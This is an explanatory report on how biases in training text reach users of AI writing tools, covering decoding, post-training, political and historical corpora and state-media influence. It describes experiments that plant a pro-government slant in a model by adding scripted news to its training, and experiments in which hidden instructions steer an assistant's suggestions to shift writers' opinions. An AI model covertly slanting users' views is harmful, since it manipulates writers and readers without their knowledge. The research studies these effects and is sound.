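# How training-data biases in AI writing tools shape users' viewpoints and decisions

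## How a bias in training text can reach a writer and a reader

AI writing tools are programs that complete, draft or rewrite a person's text. Current tools run on large language models, statistical systems that have learned from an enormous collection of text which words tend to follow which. This collection, called the training data or corpus, never covers the world evenly. Some opinions, countries and ways of describing women and men appear in it more often than others. A model can reproduce these imbalances in the sentences it offers people. It is harder to establish whether those sentences then change what people write, believe and decide.

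Many people write with AI, so a bias in its training text could reach many of them. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, a poll of Americans, found that 17% wrote with AI at least once a week in 2026, up from 12% in August 2025. About half (51%) never do. Worldwide figures are less precise. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the leading uses, but doesn't give the number of people who use it to write.

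### How a model picks the next word

A language model produces text one token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains that a higher score always means a higher probability and that each token's probability depends on the scores of all the others. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

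The scores come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this pushes the model's predictions towards the frequencies in the corpus. The procedure doesn't check whether a frequent continuation is true or fair.

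Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about standardised tests. Sixty call the tests fair, 25 call them unfair and 15 do neither. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will give the three kinds of continuation probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The text a user sees also depends on decoding, the rule by which the program uses these probabilities to choose a continuation.

The best-known decoding setting is temperature. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and if 1,000 writers each receive one suggestion, about 600 read that the tests are fair. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2. Squaring 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 gives 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.445,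 so the share of writers who read that the tests are fair rises to 0.36 divided by 0.445, or about 81%. Close to temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely continuation (greedy decoding), and all 1,000 writers get the same opinion.

| Decoding rule | Fair | Unfair | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Temperature 1 (the corpus shares) | 60% | 25% | 15% |
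| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

So a view with a moderate majority in the corpus can appear in all of the model's output. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, temperature changes how far the program explores the probabilities without changing what the model has learned. It also doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so a high temperature can make the majority view less dominant, but no temperature can make "unfair" more likely than "fair".

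Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it keeps "fair" and "unfair", which together have a probability of 85%, and drops "neither". The probability of "fair" then rises to 71%. Designers have a good reason to remove unlikely tokens, because these are more often nonsense. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calculates that if each token has a 3% risk of being implausible, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, which the model will then build on. But top-p sampling uses only probabilities, so it can remove rare opinions along with mistakes.

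The toy example simplifies in two ways. Real models also generalise from related text about schools, examinations and fairness, so their output may not match a simple count of sentences. The probabilities also depend on everything already written, so typing "Standardised tests punish poor children because" makes "unfair" much more likely. A corpus bias will therefore probably show most when the writer has given no hint of a view.

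### What post-training and hidden instructions add

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgments by people or other models about which answers are better.

Olmo 3 is a useful case because its makers release the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces how each stage affected the variety of the model's answers. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. One branch of post-training, meant for reasoning, started with about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. It then used about 200,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally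 reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. A parallel branch, meant for direct answers, drew its examples from a wider range of sources.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning branch kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the direct-answer branch kept 34%. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, but after post-training they amounted to about 1.8. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs, kept 93% of the variety.

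When the reasoning model wrote stories, its score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A person who rejects a suggestion and asks for another may get the same content in different words.

Some of this loss is welcome, because part of the variety that disappeared on mathematics and programming tasks consisted of wrong answers. That reason does not apply to questions about contested values, where the reasoning branch lost 78% of its variety. The reasoning model still produced answers that contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence. Stances also converged in the direct-answer branch. The researchers conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot repair the loss by themselves, so raising the temperature is not a full remedy.

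*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the likely mechanism. The more closely a model fits its post-training data, the less varied its output becomes, and adding more examples reduces the variety further. If those examples cover a narrower range of meanings than the corpus did, training makes the model more likely to produce meanings within that narrower range.

This doesn't tell us which view the assistant will end up expressing. A company might train its assistant to avoid taking sides, which would make "neither" the standard answer even though only 15 of the 100 sentences say it. So we can't tell from an assistant's opinion alone whether it came from the pretraining corpus. To find out, we have to examine the corpus or the base model, or change the training data and see what happens.

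A company or a researcher can also steer a model by placing hidden instructions in front of the user's own words. The model processes these instructions like any other text on the page. They change its probabilities for that piece of writing but not its weights. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, used this method in an experiment on essays about social media. Their system inserted a line, which the writers never saw, asking for an explanation of why social media is good for society (or bad, for other participants). The same method would make the toy model argue that standardised tests are unfair, regardless of what the 60 sentences contain.

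### Three kinds of writing tool

How much influence a bias can have depends on what the tool does. An inline suggestion, or autocomplete, continues the writer's sentence at the cursor, and the writer can accept it, change it or keep typing. Each suggestion is short and easy to refuse, but it appears while the writer is still deciding what to say.

Drafting tools produce a whole text from notes or a one-line request. The model can follow a position stated in the notes, but if the request is only "a paragraph on standardised tests", the model also supplies the position, and the writer first sees it in a finished paragraph.

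Rewriting tools start from a text that already has a stance. A request to shorten or polish the text should not change that stance, so any shift is easy to define as the difference in stance between the original and the rewrite. The shift is harder for the writer to notice, because they expect the text to change.

One product often combines several kinds of writing help. Gmail, which has 3 billion users according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, offers one-click replies in the user's style and can draft emails from scratch or polish existing ones. Google says the proofreading feature checks conciseness, tone and style as well as spelling and grammar.

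People mix these uses. In August 2025, YouGov found that 50% of Americans who write with AI use it to generate ideas, 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases, and 35% to write parts of a document. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) saw a similar spread in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* when they gave people a chatbot to help with an essay. Some asked it for arguments or a review of their own text, some wrote an opening paragraph and had it finish, and some had it write the entire essay.

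### From the corpus to a decision

Several things have to happen before a bias in training text can change what somebody does today, and each needs its own evidence.

For a bias in training text to reach writers and readers, it has to bias the model's output. Researchers can test whether it does by counting the opinions in the training text and comparing them with those in the model's output. A better test is to train models that differ only in their training text and compare what they produce.

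Writers ignore or rework some of the tool's suggestions, so only part of its bias reaches their texts. Suppose writers would call standardised tests fair half the time without the tool, and the tool, running at temperature 0.5, does so 81% of the time. If they adopt the tool's view in 3 texts out of 10, about 59% of their texts will call the tests fair (0.7 × 50 plus 0.3 × 81). That is a rise of 9 points, although the tool's rate is 31 points above the writers' own. The rise would be larger if writers adopted the tool's view more often, as they probably do when it drafts the whole text.

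Writing may also change the writer's attitude. Writers may come to believe a sentence that appears under their name, or they may regard it as filler and forget it. Researchers therefore measure expressed opinion, the stance that readers or classifiers find in a text, separately from the opinion that the writer reports in a survey.

Readers of the same text usually don't know whether a model helped write it. They may adopt its argument, or form an impression of the author that the author's own words would not have given them. They already encounter such text regularly. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, Chavda (2026) reports that one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing.

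Bias can affect a decision at any of these points. An official may read a model's summary of a case, write up the case with a model's help, or hold an opinion that a model's earlier suggestions shifted. The effect on decisions also has to be measured separately, because a small change of opinion can change a close decision but not a clear-cut one.

Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for the way a model's preferred opinions pass through writers to readers. In ordinary persuasion somebody composes a message for an audience, but a language model, they point out, "may be opinionated by accident".

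### Learned bias, induced bias and what an experiment can prove

A learned bias is a one-sided tendency that a model picks up by accident in training (pretraining or post-training) and shows without being instructed to. An induced bias is one that researchers give a model on purpose, typically with a hidden instruction, to study its effects. Most experiments on attitudes use induced bias.

With a hidden instruction, researchers can build two versions of the same assistant, one that favors a proposition and one that opposes it, and assign people to them at random. If the two groups end up with different opinions, the slant of the suggestions is the likely cause, since the assistants were otherwise alike. A commercial model with a learned bias has no balanced version to compare it with.

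An experiment that induces a bias shows what a slanted assistant can do, but not whether the assistants people really use are slanted that way or that strongly. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias to explore the potential for influence. In the toy example, the learned bias is 60 to 25, so a writer who asks for a second or third suggestion will probably see another view. With an induced bias of 100 to 0, the writer never would. If influence were proportional to the lead of one view over the other, the learned bias (35 points) would have about a third of the effect of the induced one (100 points), but that assumption could easily be wrong. The experiment could also understate the effect of a learned bias, because it may cover one topic in one sitting, whereas a person can be exposed to a learned bias over years of writing emails.

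Audits of learned bias have the opposite weakness. They can establish that a commercial model is biased and by how much, but they don't involve writers. Applying an experiment's findings to an audited model requires arguing that the model's bias concerns a similar topic and is strong enough to affect writers as the experiment's induced bias did.

Whichever bias they use, experimenters need a control group that does the same task without the biased tool, to show what would have happened anyway. If the control group writes without AI, the comparison mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having an assistant. Experimenters can separate the two effects by giving the control group a balanced assistant, or by comparing two assistants with opposite slants.

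An attitude shift is a change in the opinion that people report in a survey, measured against a control group or their own earlier answers. To compare shifts across different questionnaires, researchers often convert them into an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. If the control group averages 3.0 on a five-point scale, the group with the biased tool averages 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that 58% of the people who used the biased tool score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. At a d of 0.5, 69% do.

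## Political and historical text in training corpora, and the opinions models express

Language models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, and the usual explanation is that they learned this from their training text. For a long time this was mostly an assumption, because hardly anyone had counted the political documents in a corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count for three models and compares it with the models' answers.

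### Counting left and right

Ceron and colleagues chose the three models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, because their training texts do not overlap, so a skew that appears in all three cannot come from one shared dataset. They could examine post-training data only for Olmo 3, so their findings about post-training are based on a single family of models.

Dolma 3, the main training corpus of Olmo 3, is about 4 terabytes. Classifying all of it would have cost too much, so the researchers drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from it and smaller samples from the other datasets. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers non-political text, such as cancer research and football reports, as well as balanced or centrist political writing.

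| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
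| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Political documents make up only 5.4% of the pretraining text on average, and 2.5% of the post-training text, but their skew can still do harm. Once a writer has begun a sentence about immigration, the model's next suggestion depends more on the balance within the political text than on the volume of unrelated text, such as football reports. The political text in Dolma 3 is 64% left and 36% right, a slightly milder skew than the 60-to-25 split in the toy corpus on standardised tests. In Olmo 3's example answers, the split is 86% to 14%.

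Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in topic, with the former focusing on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the latter on markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A suggestion about gun laws may therefore draw on a quite different mix of opinion from one about housing, and the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents could be a poor guide to the mix on either topic.

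On news articles that people had labelled by hand, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may well understate the skew. False alarms are a bigger worry, because it also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. The false-alarm rate must be much lower on ordinary webpages, since the classifier flagged only 6% of Dolma 3 overall. But even a 2% rate would mean that nearly a third of the documents labelled political were neutral, and the ratio would then partly measure whether the classifier tends to mislabel neutral text as left- or right-leaning. Its instructions, for example, list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the legal name of an American tax.

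Among political documents from 94 well-known American news outlets, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so much of this majority reflects which outlets were included. The direction of the skew seems reliable because it appears in every corpus, but the exact ratios are less certain.

### From documents to answers

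To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One is a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. Because models often change their answers when the wording changes, the researchers used six versions of each statement (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of its meaning) and paired each version with 12 different instructions. They ran each of these 72 prompts 30 times at temperature 1, producing 2,160 answers per statement and about 516,000 per model.

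The answers yield a score between -1 (consistent opposition) and 1 (consistent support) on each of eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified training documents by whether they supported or opposed the same eight policies. A corpus's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents support more environmental protection and 217 oppose it, which gives a score of 0.59.

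The political views in the corpora mostly match those in the models' answers. Both favour a larger welfare state, international cooperation, environmental protection and a liberal society, and both oppose free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. Most of the scores on law and order are weak. The match is poorest for Pythia, whose answers slightly support tighter migration rules, while the documents in the Pile narrowly oppose them (533 to 459). Across seven model-dataset pairings, the correlation between the two sets of scores averages 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

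### What the correlation can and cannot show

Five of the seven pairings behind that average involve versions of Olmo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation is 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the estimates are very uncertain. Falcon 2's 95% confidence interval, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

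The eight issues are also not independent tests, because support counts as left-wing on four of them and as right-wing on the other four. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the other four, so the correlation will be high even if the details don't match. Based on RefinedWeb's document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal force would correlate with the corpus at 0.91, higher than Falcon 2's actual figure. The result is therefore good evidence that the models and their corpora share a left lean, but much weaker evidence that the models reproduce their corpora's views issue by issue.

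The corpora also resemble one another closely. The scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Since Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, its correlation with the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91. The method therefore can't show that a model got its views from its own corpus rather than from some shared influence.

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish cause. Establishing cause requires changing the training text and checking whether the models' opinions change too. The 2025 paper *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which further training on partisan text shifted models' political orientation. A pretraining experiment with state-controlled media took the same approach.

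### Supreme Court cases and the American public

A corpus can lean left because the population does, and a model that reflects the corpus would then also reflect the public. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and voting rules. In earlier surveys, political scientists had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, collecting 30 answers per case from each. They also searched five corpora for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the Court's ruling from 1 to 5.

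The views in written text can differ widely from public opinion. When the Court upheld lethal injection, 79% of survey respondents agreed with the ruling, including 71% of Democrats. Documents about the case in Dolma, an earlier corpus in the series that Olmo 3 uses, averaged 2.25, on the opposing side of the scale, so people who publish their views on the death penalty online are evidently not representative of Americans.

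The opinions expressed by two versions of the first OLMo model correlated with those in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version correlated significantly with the public as a whole, and both were significantly closer to the corpus than to any human group. But Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with the corpus closest to its own training data and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a gap that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public.

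This is a better test than the one on eight broad issues because it has four times as many data points and also tests a rival explanation. Its result is more modest, since a correlation of 0.63 accounts for about 40% of the variation between cases, though any errors in finding and rating the documents would have lowered that figure. The similarity between corpora is a problem here too, since GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with Dolma.

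### Pretraining or post-training?

Before any training on example answers or preferences, Olmo 3's base model already takes stances in the same directions as the finished assistant, and these stances correlate with Dolma 3 at 0.92. This is evidence against fully attributing Olmo 3's left lean to the people whose judgments guide post-training, a popular explanation for the lean.

Post-training may still add to the lean. The political documents in Olmo 3's example answers favour the left by a much wider margin than those in its pretraining text, and take significantly stronger positions on five of the eight issues. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* reports that earlier studies found a stronger left lean in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. But base models are poor at answering questionnaires. If a base model fails to answer the question half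 the time, its score will be near zero whichever side its text would otherwise favour, and post-training can make the lean look stronger just by teaching the model to answer.

Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the OLMo models' answers and their post-training data. But only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in one post-training dataset and only 10 in the other, so this result isn't evidence against an effect.

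Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model's responses leaned left on some issues and right on others. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster for the American people. After post-training, the model answered every political prompt with a balanced overview.

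Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from their format. A model that must agree or disagree can't reply that there are arguments on both sides, even if it would in free text. This objection applies to the 239 voting-advice statements and the Supreme Court questions, but not to the document counts. It matters less for writing tools, which often have to take a side too. An autocomplete that finishes a sentence in four words has little room for several perspectives, and a persuasive paragraph has to argue for one side. A model that gives balanced direct answers could also still lean in other tasks, such as editing people's posts.

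Tam then examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Her earlier work had found a direction in them that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. After post-training, the 84 prompts spanned less than a quarter of their former range along this direction, but the direction was still present. Pushing the activations along it could still make the post-trained model's writing more partisan, though sometimes towards the opposite party from the one intended. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without erasing it, so a prompt that appeals to a user's party identity might bring it back.

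Tam tested one small model from 2024 and measured both its base and post-trained versions along a direction derived from the post-trained one, so the base model's scores are hard to interpret. Still, her examples suggest how post-training changes what a writer gets. The base model continued an unfinished sentence with partisan text, taking whichever side the opening words suggested, while the post-trained model responded with a list of arguments.

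### A century of stereotypes in print

Older text offers another way to study the link between a corpus and the models trained on it, because historians know a good deal about how opinions and working lives changed. Nikhil Garg, Londa Schiebinger and colleagues took this approach in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018), which predates the era of large language models.

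A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Garg and colleagues compared embeddings built from American text from successive decades of the twentieth century. They measured gender stereotypes by calculating whether an occupation's embedding was closer to those of words for women, such as "she", or words for men, such as "he".

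As the share of women in an occupation rose or fell in census data, the occupation's name moved closer to or further from words for women in the embeddings. The embeddings also reflected the women's movement of the 1960s and changes in ethnic stereotypes. "Barbaric" and "monstrous" were among the adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames in the 1910s, while the list for the 1990s included "inhibited" and "passive".

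These associations in the embeddings came from the text, not from programmers, and they changed when the text did. But the method can't separate prejudice from facts about employment. "Nurse" may lie close to "she" because most nurses were women, because writers assumed they were, or both. A writing tool built on such text would suggest "she" in all three cases.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

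Developers have now trained language models only on old text. Unlike embeddings, which only associate words, these models can state an opinion and give a reason for it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie complete sentences adapted from old opinion surveys. Its completions described the death penalty for murderers as justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for "a crime so dreadful", and hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable because it prevents the child from doing worse. They described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in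 marriage". The researchers sampled talkie's answers repeatedly and prioritized the most frequent position, so these answers are probably not outliers, but they discarded answers that were incoherent, too long or too hard for participants to guess.

These opinions persisted through post-training that involved a current AI model. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade how well its answers followed instructions. After this process, a smaller version was answering in listicles. If talkie picked up a modern format but still approved of spanking, post-training that doesn't target opinions may leave many of them in place. This is a guess from a few examples, and nobody knows how talkie would have answered without Claude's influence.

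Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on present-day web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They compared the two models' scores on tests of language, numeracy and knowledge. Asking both base models moral questions would come close to the ideal experiment, in which only the corpus differs.

It would not be perfect, because later text slips into old corpora. The 13-billion-parameter version of talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to prevent such leaks in their model, TypewriterLM. They built its example answers from the vocabulary of documents published before 1913, but the model still produced a response about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a periodical that the library catalogue had dated by the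 year its first volume appeared. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in, and would be harder to detect than later facts.

A period model also doesn't represent the views of everyone who lived in the period. Books from Harvard Library's collections make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". The makers of Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, discuss the same limit. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report from a workshop on such models that the outcome depends on which documents survived, which ones libraries digitised and which languages dominate. The mismatch between Harvard's books and the people of 1913 resembles the one between web text and the American public in the Supreme Court study.

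Opinions from an old corpus can also affect people today. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current model, and predict the model's moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. People often believe that morals have declined, and talkie weakened this belief more than GPT-5.5 did, with an effect size of 0.56.

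The bias in talkie was learned from its training text rather than induced by a hidden instruction. The study differs from everyday AI writing in two ways. Participants knew the model was trained on old text and could treat its answers as evidence about the past, whereas people who accept an autocomplete suggestion usually know nothing about its training corpus. The researchers also measured what participants thought of people in the past, not whether participants' own opinions moved closer to those of 1930.

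## State-controlled media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) added news scripted by the Chinese government to a model's training text and measured how its answers changed. This experiment is one of six studies in their *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*. In the other five, they searched a public corpus for such text, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, and compared the answers those models give in different languages.

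China is a convenient case to study because its government's influence on the news can be traced. Central state bodies write articles and direct newspapers to print them, so the same wording appears in many newspapers. In earlier work, members of the team had identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 as scripted this way. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

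### Searching a public corpus

CulturaX, a multilingual training corpus drawn from the Common Crawl archive of webpages, contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. To find state-coordinated text among them, the researchers compared sequences of five consecutive words. The sentence "the meeting stressed the leading role of the party" contains five such sequences, and two documents that share many of them probably have a common source. The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1 and counted 0.2 or higher as a match. Even a low score can indicate copying, because a webpage also contains menus and advertisements that dilute any copied passage. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

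More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading novels. A developer who blocked every official outlet would therefore still collect most of this text.

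The researchers also report that matching documents are 41 times as common in CulturaX as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages hosted on a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text by the same method, the ratio fell to about 12, which is a fairer comparison.

### What commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Models can sometimes recite passages from their training text, especially passages that occurred many times. The researchers selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese webpages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, at temperature zero, and compared each model's ending with the real one. They counted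 an ending as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to be changed to match the original.

The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. In one case, a model correctly ended a string of party slogans with "strengthen the Four Confidences, and achieve the Two Upholds".

To check whether slogans are simply easy to guess, the researchers looked up how the same ten-word openings continued in about 9.5 million other documents. The openings of the state phrases had more varied continuations than those of the ordinary phrases, which included website disclaimers, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The researchers also tested 6,499 longer passages, chosen at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models closely reproduced the second half of only 37, but even that many would be a strange coincidence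 if the models had never seen the articles or copies of them.

The 3–10% range is evidence that the training data included state media, but it doesn't show how much was there or whether it affected the opinions in the models' output. Nor does it estimate how much state media the models memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised.

### Adding scripted news to an open model

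For the experiment, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with public weights whose original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining in three versions. One received scripted news. Another received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general Chinese webpages of similar length, after the researchers removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media. All three versions then received the same post-training, mostly in English.

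The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the original Llama model, which had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the further-trained model's answer about half the time. With just 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

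The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference after 64,000 examples:

| Added text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese webpages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country |

The order was not this clear for every question, so the average over 144 questions is better evidence than any single answer. For example, when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on general webpages answered yes and described a multi-party system, while the model trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules.

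This is causal evidence because the versions began as the same model and had the same post-training, so the added text must explain the difference in their answers. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that the effect doesn't come merely from training on Chinese news about similar subjects. The researchers induced this bias, but through training text rather than a hidden instruction, so the experiment more closely imitates how a learned bias arises.

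The experiment is still an imperfect imitation of commercial training. The scripted news came near the end of the model's training, and later text tends to have more influence. Every added document in that version was scripted, compared with 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The effect became smaller when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a commercial assistant with extensive Chinese post-training might show less of it. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

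The effect was strongest when questions were asked in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which both share some of the model's tokens with Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### One question, two languages

Waight and colleagues first tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked 70 questions about China, such as whether its parliament is a "rubber stamp", and 191 about other countries, each in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. The research assistants rated the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China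 and 52.8% of the time for the others.

In 2024 the researchers extended the test to 828 questions about six countries and used language models to judge the answers. For questions about China, the answer was more favourable when the question was asked in Chinese in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. Some models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

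The researchers also tested questions they hadn't written themselves, taking 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

A language gap alone doesn't prove that the government caused it. People may write more warmly about their own country even without censorship, and English text may be unfairly hostile to China. The Llama experiment is consistent with this explanation, since even general Chinese webpages made the answers more favourable. But those webpages still reflected state influence, because removing copied propaganda doesn't restore the criticism that censors have deleted. The gap therefore combines at least two effects, and nobody has measured their relative size in a commercial model.

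### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media affects models, the same pattern should appear outside China. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Text in Turkmen or Vietnamese, for example, comes largely from one country's media system, unlike text in Spanish. In early 2025, the researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

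The answer in the national language was more often the more favourable of the two in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be more critical in the national language.

This evidence is correlational, because the researchers couldn't assign levels of press freedom to countries. The six countries in the freest category (Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania) are all in northern Europe. They differ from Turkmenistan and Tajikistan in wealth, in how much text they put online and in many other ways that could affect a model's answers.

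When the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China instead, the pattern mostly disappeared, so these languages don't simply make a model's answers more favorable to every government. The main result also held when they replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, and when they used other measures of media freedom. But these checks can't rule out that people in less free countries praise their own governments for reasons unrelated to media control.

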